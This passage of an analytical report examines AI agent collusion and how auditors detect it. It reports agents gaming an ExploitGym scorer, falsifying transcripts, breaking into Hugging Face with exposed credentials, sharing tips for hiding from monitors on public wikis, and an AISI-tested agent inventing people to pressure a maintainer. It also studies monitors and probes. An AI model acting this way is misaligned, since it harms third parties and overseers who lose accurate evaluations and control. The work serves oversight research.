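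LLM agents may produce much weaker correlations that still cost sellers money. The same researchers had 20 models, each under three prompts, bid in a simulated auction. After accounting for everything an auditor could see, two agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with almost zero for agents running on different models. A screen designed for the Ethereum auctions would not detect a correlation this small.

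Firms that happen to buy the same model haven't coordinated, so they aren't colluding in the sense used here. They resemble the coding agents that all skipped the same safety check. But two bidders could produce a similar pattern on purpose by using a shared secret key to choose their bids, and that would be collusion. Regulators might not be able to tell the two cases apart from the bids alone. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market has. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

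### Testing whether a seller's choices make sense

A regulator that can demand a seller's own records can ask whether the seller behaved like a competitor. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a statistical test for this. It is based on calibrated regret, which measures how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. Let $p_t$ be the price in period $t$, $u_t(p)$ the profit that a price $p$ would have earned in that period with rivals' prices unchanged, and $\phi$ a rule that swaps each price for another. The regret over $T$ periods is

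$$R = \max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\phi(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

Suppose a mattress costs €190 to make, and an agent charges €214 and sells 10 a day, for a daily profit of €240. If the records suggest that it would have sold 18 a day at €208, it could have made €324, so its regret, the profit it gave up, is at least €84 a day. An ordinary competitor would have cut the price, but a cartel member wouldn't, because it expects the others to retaliate. The test can catch tacit collusion because it holds rivals' prices fixed, which leaves out the threat of retaliation.

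The test's weak point is the seller's cost. If the maker persuades the regulator that the mattress costs €205 to make, €214 appears to earn €90 a day and €208 only €54, so the regret from not choosing €208 disappears. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found the same problem in simulations. Q-learning sellers that charged too much failed the test when the regulator had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. The regulator therefore has to investigate costs as well as prices.

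The test also requires an estimate of what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The original version required sellers to try every possible price occasionally, which few would want to do. The 2025 version lets them skip some prices but uses a worst-case assumption about what those prices would have earned, so an honest seller that has hardly varied its price may struggle to pass.

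Hartline and colleagues show that it isn't enough to test only whether the seller could have done better with one fixed price throughout. In their example, one seller leads a rival's learning program into charging high prices for a sizeable share of the time. Both earn more than they would under competition, and both pass this simpler test.

Calibrated regret can also miss the matching bids that Xu and colleagues describe. Honest bids vary for reasons an auditor can't explain, so even honest bidders appear to have some regret. In simulations, the coordinated bidders showed no more regret than the honest ones, so a test lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. That result depends on how much of the variation in real bids is noise, which the researchers haven't established.

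Sellers that are merely bad at pricing also fail the test, presumably including the GPT sellers. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think regulators could reasonably require every seller to use an algorithm that passes. Such a rule would protect buyers from incompetent agents as well as collusive ones, but failing the test wouldn't prove collusion.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

An auditor with access to the agents can test directly for the threat of retaliation that sustains a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes how to do this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and comparing its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the auditor forces one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival also drops to 1.63, it has matched the cut in full. Even an agent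 that maximizes only its current profit will match about 30% to 45% of a cut, so the auditor looks for a larger response that also makes the cut unprofitable.

The test flagged Q-learning programs, which responded to price cuts with cuts 1.3 times as large. Of nine combinations of model and prompt with no training in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, by matching them in full, but its prices reached cartel-like levels in just two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

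These results also weaken one argument that agents colluded in the earlier experiments. Fish and colleagues observed that their agents tended to lower prices after a rival did, and considered this consistent with punishment. The replay study found the same pattern in an agent instructed to care only about the current period, which had no reason to punish. This does not affect Fish and colleagues' evidence that fear of price wars raises prices, because an agent can fear punishment even if its rivals would never punish it.

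It matters to buyers whether the sellers would really punish a price cut, because if they would, a newcomer that undercuts them may start a price war it can't afford. If they keep their price high only out of habit or misplaced fear, a newcomer can undercut them safely. Some of the trained pairs in the replay study behaved this way, and a 10% cut against them was profitable.

An auditor should include large price cuts in the test. In pairs that did match price cuts, a cut of up to 5% was still profitable and a cut of 20% was not, so a test with only small cuts would have missed the punishment. Forcing a cut for only one period would also miss agents that retaliate only after several. The auditor should replay the agents with the same memory and the same view of rivals' prices that they have when the firms run them, because Bichler and colleagues found that these details matter a lot.

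The greatest obstacle is access. An auditor needs every seller's agent to copy a market, and sellers have no reason to volunteer them. Agents that run on a commercial provider's servers are also hard to copy exactly. When the researchers ran identical copies of OpenAI's models with no forced price cut, the copies gave the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, compared with at least 94% for models the researchers hosted themselves. An auditor can average out that noise over many replays or build a replica of the market for the agents to trade in, but a buyer with only a €214 receipt can do neither.

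## When overseers are harmed

Every audit described so far relies on records, which colluding agents can falsify. An overseer with false records no longer knows what agents can do or have done, and neither does anyone who relies on its reports.

ExploitGym tests hacking ability by asking an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model, so a model that solved all the others would score 78%. If it also fooled the scorer on the remaining 198, it would score 100%, and its developer would overestimate its hacking ability. A model that can fake a pass on this test might also fake one on a test of whether it obeys its limits, so the mistake is a concern even though it would probably lead the developer to add safeguards.

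### A message board inside a test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym at the same time, and some of them began to collude. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

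OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal service, and some found they could leave each other notes there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent posted a request for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

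Within hours, the agents could work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a stricter scorer, one that would read each agent's transcript (the record of its actions and their results) and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, in case seeing them early gave them away. The agents spent about four days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI's scorer didn't include it, so they could have submitted the flags for full marks straight away.

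One agent coordinated much of this work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. When one hesitated, another argued that the first agent's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others.

METR saw very few explicit trades among the agents and no sign of free-riding. In a cartel, by contrast, each member has a reason to cheat. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate because they did better in training when they collaborated. The agents sometimes overwrote each other's files and quarreled about it, but an overseer can't count on a coalition like this to break up on its own.

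The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find information about the scorer. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and by the afternoon of 11 July they were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

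A large group of agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. METR found only three to six agents that had considered telling a human, and none did. Some saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

### Altered transcripts

Agents falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases the researchers knew about. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the transcript shows a different word. All the falsifications METR found were small tests like this, and the agents had to take visible steps to prepare them. As far as METR could tell, no agent managed to erase something already in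 its transcript.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR believes a grader checking for honest work would have used the same transcripts METR examined. OpenAI may have been describing other attempts, made during training, or its monitors may read a separate record. Until someone settles this, an auditor shouldn't treat those transcripts as a complete account of what the agents did.

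Nobody has shown that the incident produced a false score. METR didn't look closely at the agents' final submissions, and the sudden stop on 12 July probably prevented many agents from submitting at all. But OpenAI's evaluators were entitled to separate attempts by separate agents, and they lost those even where the work was honest. Some agents worked together on the intended solutions, and a solution that several agents found together doesn't show what one could do alone.

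### Three warnings before the attack

The agents of 8 July left each other notes, but OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had used the same software service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

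A week later, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage of the service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness the agents had used, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize at the time that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Its staff had identified the board more than a week earlier.

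The alarm that finally led to action came on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. By then, Hugging Face had shut out its intruders and told the public about the breach. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after that attack had ended.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is easier to design a monitor for an incident one already understands. And on 27 June, the run continued even though the alarm worked and the diagnosis was correct.

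### Sorting the losses

| Victim | What it lost |
|---|---|
| Overseers: OpenAI's evaluation staff and the scorer they relied on | Independent attempts and reliable transcripts, and possibly accurate scores |
| Deployer: OpenAI | Control of its software service and later of other research systems, plus the cost of an outage, a rebuild and shutting down the research model |
| Third parties: Hugging Face, its customers and others | Four private code repositories, credentials and some private data from Hugging Face; control of a sandbox that another company's customer had rented; use of a stranger's storage account |
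| Users | Nothing known |

OpenAI appears twice because it lost two different things. Even if it had authorised its agents to attack its own software service, as companies do in security exercises, the evaluators would still have lost their independent attempts. The users' row is empty because, according to OpenAI, the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Agents did download a large private file from a Hugging Face customer's account, but Hugging Face's customers are third parties rather than users because they weren't relying on any of the agents.

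The agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, mainly to fool a scorer. This also weakens the objection that agents fool an overseer only as a step towards harming someone else. An auditor who classified the case by its largest loss would record it as a cyberattack, and might fix the network without fixing the test.

### Did the agents mean to deceive people?

METR found that when agents reasoned about altering their transcripts, they always had the automated scorer in mind. They rarely wrote about hiding from humans, and the clearest examples concerned Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. In one, an agent labelled a malicious code change as a harmless diagnostic. The agents didn't disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

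This seems the best reading of the July transcripts, but it isn't very reassuring. The agents put great effort into fooling the one check they thought they faced. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had expected a person to read their transcripts, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how agents might behave in other circumstances. A falsified result also misleads any person who reads it, whoever the agent meant it for.

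More direct evidence of agents evading people came on 4 September 2026, when four researchers from a group called the Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a web research test in which the agents' internet access was supposedly controlled so that they could read websites but not write on them. They found a way to write anyway, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' count of 18,000 posts on an obscure German programming wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that over about six weeks, agents using 3,700 different names shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

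Some posts discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that agents shared tips for hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. The moderators oversaw their own site, and the agents were plainly trying to evade them. But agents can evade a moderator who deletes pages without deceiving the people who run the test.

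The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records. They inferred the agents' origin partly from their names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. Anyone can type a name, so the names alone were weak evidence. But the posts also stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had viewed the site, and OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

Other volunteers have since found traces of agents on at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). On one of them, a wiki about chemistry that a schoolteacher had set up, agents left each other useful links in nearly 30 edits. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers keep finding more, so the total is unknown.

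### A maintainer under pressure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

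In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to pressure one into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

A maintainer checks code on behalf of everyone who uses the project, so this agent tried to deceive a human overseer, though not the people evaluating it. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than a simulation. Most of this was not collusion, because it was one agent using several false identities.

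The part that does look like collusion received less attention. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no agent had to escape containment to do this. But because later agents had used this help, AISI could no longer treat their runs as fresh attempts.

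### Is it a problem if agents talk?

OpenAI argues that communication between agents isn't a problem in itself. It trains models to divide work among helpers and exchange information through an official tool, and believes that agents carried this habit over to improvised channels. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data the agents were supposed to keep to themselves, rose sharply.

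Agents that talk are colluding only if somebody loses something they were entitled to, so OpenAI is right about agents in general. But in a test of individual ability, the evaluator loses as soon as the agents share their work. A monitor that ignores messages until they lead to a break-in would therefore protect Hugging Face but not the evaluation. Auditors probably shouldn't rely on counting messages either, because in OpenAI's figures the number of messages changed little while their content got worse.

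### Records that agents can't rewrite

Some agents in the July incident deleted or edited log files on their own machines. This had no effect, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. But a log that agents can't edit may still contain false results if the agents control the machine that reports them, as happened with these transcripts.

An auditor therefore needs a second record from another source. If the hotel chain's purchasing agent reports that it asked three suppliers for quotes, the mail server should show three emails, and the suppliers should have received them. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face this way. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating its own breach.

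Comparing two records can also show whether an auditor has been given enough data. METR started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, and METR found the agents behind 99 of 100 random messages. With a sample of that size, up to about 5% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, but the first set missed an estimated 70% of the activity. METR didn't discover that agents had falsified results until it had the fuller set.

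Records also have to be copied before agents can edit them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained powers that might have let them edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but can't rule it out.

### Reading many runs together

Most evaluators assess each run separately, but a single transcript can be misleading without the others. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A reviewer who read only the later transcripts might have concluded that those agents had done this without help from earlier agents. The same problem arises in AISI's exercise, where later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had created.

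A small sample of runs can miss a coalition. Suppose 30,000 agents take a test and 1,200 (4%) collude. A reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has a 44% chance of seeing no colluders. With 75 transcripts, the chance falls to about 5%. But many of the July transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so even 75 would be too much for a person to read closely.

Looking for patterns across all the runs is more efficient. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the test. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the board. An evaluator could start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved, and check whether the agents mention each other or use the same files.

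Removing impossible tasks would also help, just as fixing an unworkable rule can stop checkers from approving work they haven't read. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so AISI is adding checks that one exists. This probably won't be enough, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

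Anderson argues that monitors should be separate models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family. Copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same circumstances, so a feature of the environment that misleads the agents could also mislead the monitor.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI had the information to stop the agents on 27 June, and AISI's experience suggests that agents can be stopped quickly. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that disguises the origin of traffic. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the agents in AISI's exercise had been active since 25 July, and nobody had noticed earlier because AISI was not monitoring the exercise as it ran.

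Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert can end an experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense when a pause costs much less than a breach. If a pause costs €10,000 and a breach €1 million, pausing is worthwhile when it has a more than 1% chance of preventing a breach. But staff who see 99 false alarms for every real one may stop taking them seriously.

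Agents could raise an alarm if they had an obvious way to do so. In the July incident, one agent noticed a serious security breach and considered notifying someone, but noted that there was no user to tell. A reporting channel would be easy to add, but it would probably not help much, since most of the agents that recognised the attack as wrong took part anyway.

### Investigators from outside

Outside investigators can report what a developer missed or would rather not publish. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and questioned nine researchers. OpenAI gave it transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI also made redactions to the published report, but METR says they removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes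 otherwise.

But OpenAI decided what METR would investigate. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans for prevention. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, argued that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. That seems too harsh on the findings, since METR exposed the gaps in its first dataset and contradicted OpenAI about the altered transcripts, but it is a fairer criticism of the scope, because METR had no say over whether to look at other incidents.

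Outside investigators cannot examine an incident until someone discloses it, whatever the law requires the company to report. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them it refused to answer. OpenAI has since said, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, that it is "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

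METR also had to delegate most of its reading to AI. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers could check only part of it. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one described the malicious code change with the harmless label but didn't make clear that the label was deceptive.

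METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, though it was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. This weakens the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans more than it weakens the count of falsified transcripts. If the model read the evidence leniently, it would have overlooked deception, so there may have been more than METR reported, whereas anyone can check the falsified results.

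METR could have measured this leniency by mixing in transcripts with known deceptions, much as a deployer can test its checkers with planted faults. It could also have had another developer's model repeat part of the analysis. But OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so it might not agree to show whole transcripts to a competitor's model.

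## What messages and model internals can show an auditor

Auditors use test shoppers, price screens and planted faults to look for particular kinds of loss. They can also study the agents themselves, either by reading what the agents write or by examining the activations of the models they run on. These two methods don't depend on the kind of loss, so in principle they could help every kind of victim.

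### Monitors that read conversations

The simplest way to monitor conversations is to give an LLM judge a transcript and ask whether the agents are secretly coordinating. Researchers can also train a classifier on the words of transcripts they have labelled as honest or collusive.

A judge's success depends heavily on what it knows to look for. Rose and colleagues tested judges on 40 simulated blackjack sessions. In half of them, two of the four players were secretly counting cards together.

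| Judge | Collusive sessions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no hints | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, warned about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no hints | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, warned about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, warned and with examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

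Without hints, Claude flagged every session, which is no more useful than flagging almost none. The perfect score in the last row required examples of the same scheme. A hotel chain may know what an inflated order looks like, but OpenAI could hardly have had examples of agents passing notes through a software service before agents first did it.

### What nobody said

A better judge won't help if the colluders say nothing revealing. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) measures how often this happens in simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discuss two options for four rounds and then vote. The evidence favours one option, but some agents are privately told to push the other, the target, without anyone noticing. Colluders can message each other privately, and the monitor sees only the public discussion.

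In one episode, a committee considers whether to fix security holes in voting software before an election. Two members agree in private to play down the risk. One of them then tells the committee that the holes are hard to exploit in practice, a claim that reads like an ordinary technical opinion.

The researchers labelled which option each message argued for and gave a classifier every member's public position in every round. When they allowed false alarms in 1% of the other episodes, the classifier caught only 5% of collusion attempts before the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the target. Most of these silent attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful attempts.

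In Mohsin and Rahman's results, a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts and the best LLM judge caught 25%, perhaps because tone and phrasing contain clues. Both rates exceed the 5% that Mohsin and Rahman treat as a ceiling for anyone reading the public record. The true ceiling is unknown, though both methods missed at least three quarters of attempts.

An auditor who could read the private messages could potentially detect much more, because the two committee members made their deal there in plain words. A deployer should therefore check that it has the messages from every channel its agents use before choosing a better judge. Even a complete set of messages can mislead, since Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude and then didn't.

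### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers record the activations of agents they know to be colluding and agents they know to be honest, and then find the combination of these numbers that best separates the two groups. In the probes that Rose and colleagues use, each number has a weight, and an agent's score is the weighted sum:

$$s = \sum_k d_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the agent's $k$-th activation, rescaled so that activations are comparable, and $d_k$ is its weight. With two activations, 2 and 1, and weights 0.6 and 0.8, the score would be 2.0.

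Researchers usually summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on NARCBench, their benchmark of 50 committee scenarios. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. Two of the four members learn that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and are told to argue for that patient on clinical grounds. The researchers ran each scenario with and without colluders, and kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.

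They tried five ways of combining the agents' scores or activations into one number for the group. The simplest takes the highest score. Another assumes that two of the four agents are colluding, and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If all four agents scored about 2 because the topic was shady, the highest score would still raise an alarm, but the difference would be near zero. The other three methods use the spread of the scores, the similarity of the agents' activations, or all the activations together.

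On the committee scenarios, detection reached an AUROC of 1.00 for every model the researchers tested, even in fields the probe hadn't seen in training. Without retraining, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.93 on different tasks, such as reviewing code and recommending stocks. But at a 1% false alarm rate on those tasks, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With Qwen3-32B and two colluders, the best AUROC on these tasks fell from 0.88 for groups of four to 0.64 for groups of eight.

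*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival detector, AcMAS, which averages the activations of agents doing ordinary work and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. The researchers attacked some agents with malicious prompts or messages and measured detection by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. AcMAS scored 0.94 when the agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when each worked at its own pace. Earlier methods based on maps of which agents communicate with each other scored 0.72 and 0.38, respectively.

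### The agents who refused

In these tests, only the colluding or compromised agents had received bad instructions, so a monitor could do well just by detecting those instructions. An auditor who relied on such a monitor might accuse a purchasing agent that had refused a supplier's offer of a kickback.

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark to separate the instruction to collude from the decision to do so. It has 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 episodes in which a review board decides whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw. Some agents receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they have decided not to take part, and they then refuse in the private channel. Other agents have a private channel and an honest reason to use it.

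A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The code for AcMAS isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detector. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers, 76% of agents that coordinated honestly, and 19% of agents with no special instructions.

They then trained a better probe, using refusers and other innocent agents as examples of honest behaviour. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, and before the vote it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a refuser's prompt contains a note that a colluder's lacks, so the probe could have been detecting the instruction without the note rather than collusion itself.

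The researchers ran the same messages through the model again after deleting the instruction and the private conversation. Colluders and refusers now had the same kind of prompt as any honest agent and differed only in what they had written. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so most of its success had come from the prompt.

The drop was smaller in other settings, where the AUROC fell to 0.75 on code review and to 0.80 and 0.77 when the committee agents ran on two other models. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the probe was not trained on messages without their instructions. Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the prompts unchanged. The probe flagged 59% of episodes in which colluders received the instruction but never acted on it, compared with 90% of episodes in which they did. The decision to collude therefore affects the score, but the instruction alone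 is often enough for the probe to flag an episode.

A monitor that detects instructions still has some use. A deployer would want to know about an instruction hidden in a web page that its agent reads, even if the agent refuses to follow it. But a deployer that has its agents' full prompts can look for the instruction there. Mohsin and Rahman's word-count classifier caught 49% of attempts when applied to the prompts, compared with 86% for the probe. An LLM judge might do much better on the prompts, but they did not test one.

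### Scores that include the outcome

The timing of a test can also inflate its results. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful if every colluder voted for the target. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target detects nothing before the vote, but reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after it without using the discussion at all. The two LLM judges they tested scored 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it.

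They say that NARCBench's committee scenarios have the same flaw, but this is less clear. Rose and colleagues write in one place that they averaged activations over the three discussion rounds before the vote, and in another that they took them at the final vote. Either way, they discarded runs in which the colluders hadn't voted as instructed, so their committee results don't show how well the probes detect failed attempts.

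An auditor investigating last year's orders can use the outcomes and doesn't need a probe to read them. A monitor meant to stop collusion has to work before the outcome is known, and its test should include failed attempts at collusion.

### Can a probe read a decision?

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the collusion instruction and telling them that taking part was optional. 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so a probe trained to tell them apart couldn't rely on the instruction. On new scenarios, the probe separated refusers from the clearest joiners with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction deleted, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

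The activations contain some trace of the decision, but too little for a reliable alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe caught 19% of committee attempts. Training it on more kinds of honest agents raised this to 45%, though that figure may be slightly inflated because it comes from the best of several versions the researchers tried. Adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help. Honest agents that coordinated in private caused the worst false alarms, which suggests that the probe partly detects private agreement of any kind. That would be a serious problem in a company whose agents routinely make legitimate arrangements.

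A goal can also come from training, in which case the prompt won't reveal it. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed. In a pilot, agents running on this copy voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents running on the original model or on a copy trained on honest replies never did. The probe that had mostly been detecting instructions separated the collusive copy from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995.

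However, at the threshold the researchers had set earlier, this probe flagged all the collusive runs and also 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The decision probe flagged none of the honest runs but only 14% of the collusive ones. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected traces of the colluders' replies rather than a goal.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

All these colluders had been instructed or trained to collude. The results are much weaker for agents that start colluding on their own, like the pairs that accepted each other's work without reading the log. In that game, Rose and colleagues' best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of their five methods did no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on the game's published episodes.

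Their word-count classifier scored 0.89 on the same episodes, which they attribute to the agents colluding openly in their messages. Rose and colleagues hardly ever found the coordination put into words, but they studied different runs and searched the agents' justifications and private notes rather than the messages between them. A classifier can also detect a change in vocabulary that a judge would not see in any single sentence. For this kind of collusion, a deployer would currently do better to start with the messages.

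Rose and colleagues also imitated part of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident by giving agents a message board that contained a request to share a solution. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted one. The methods scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but four cases are too few to say much about how well probes would have worked in the real incident.

### Other checks on a monitor

Before relying on a monitor, an auditor should check how well a trivial one performs. Mohsin and Rahman separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88 using only message length, number of messages, speaking order and committee size. The same features scored 0.54 against refusers. A high score against ordinary agents alone is therefore weak evidence that a monitor detects collusion itself.

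A test also needs enough honest episodes to measure the false alarm rate. Rose and colleagues had only 36 honest runs on their harder tasks, so one false alarm would give a rate of nearly 3%. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 36 runs could have a true rate of up to about 8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest episodes with no false alarms.

The false-alarm rate can also change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review without adjusting it, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A deployer can correct this by resetting the threshold on its own agents' work. This requires no examples of collusion, but the deployer needs to be fairly sure that the work is honest.

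### Five real alarms and a hundred false ones

Even with the right threshold, most alarms will be false if collusion is rare. Suppose the hotel chain's agents complete 10,000 purchasing episodes a year and collude in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 45% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate will raise four or five true alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of the 9,990 honest episodes). About one alarm in 23 is real, and more than half of the collusion goes undetected.

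If $b$ is the share of episodes that are collusive, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

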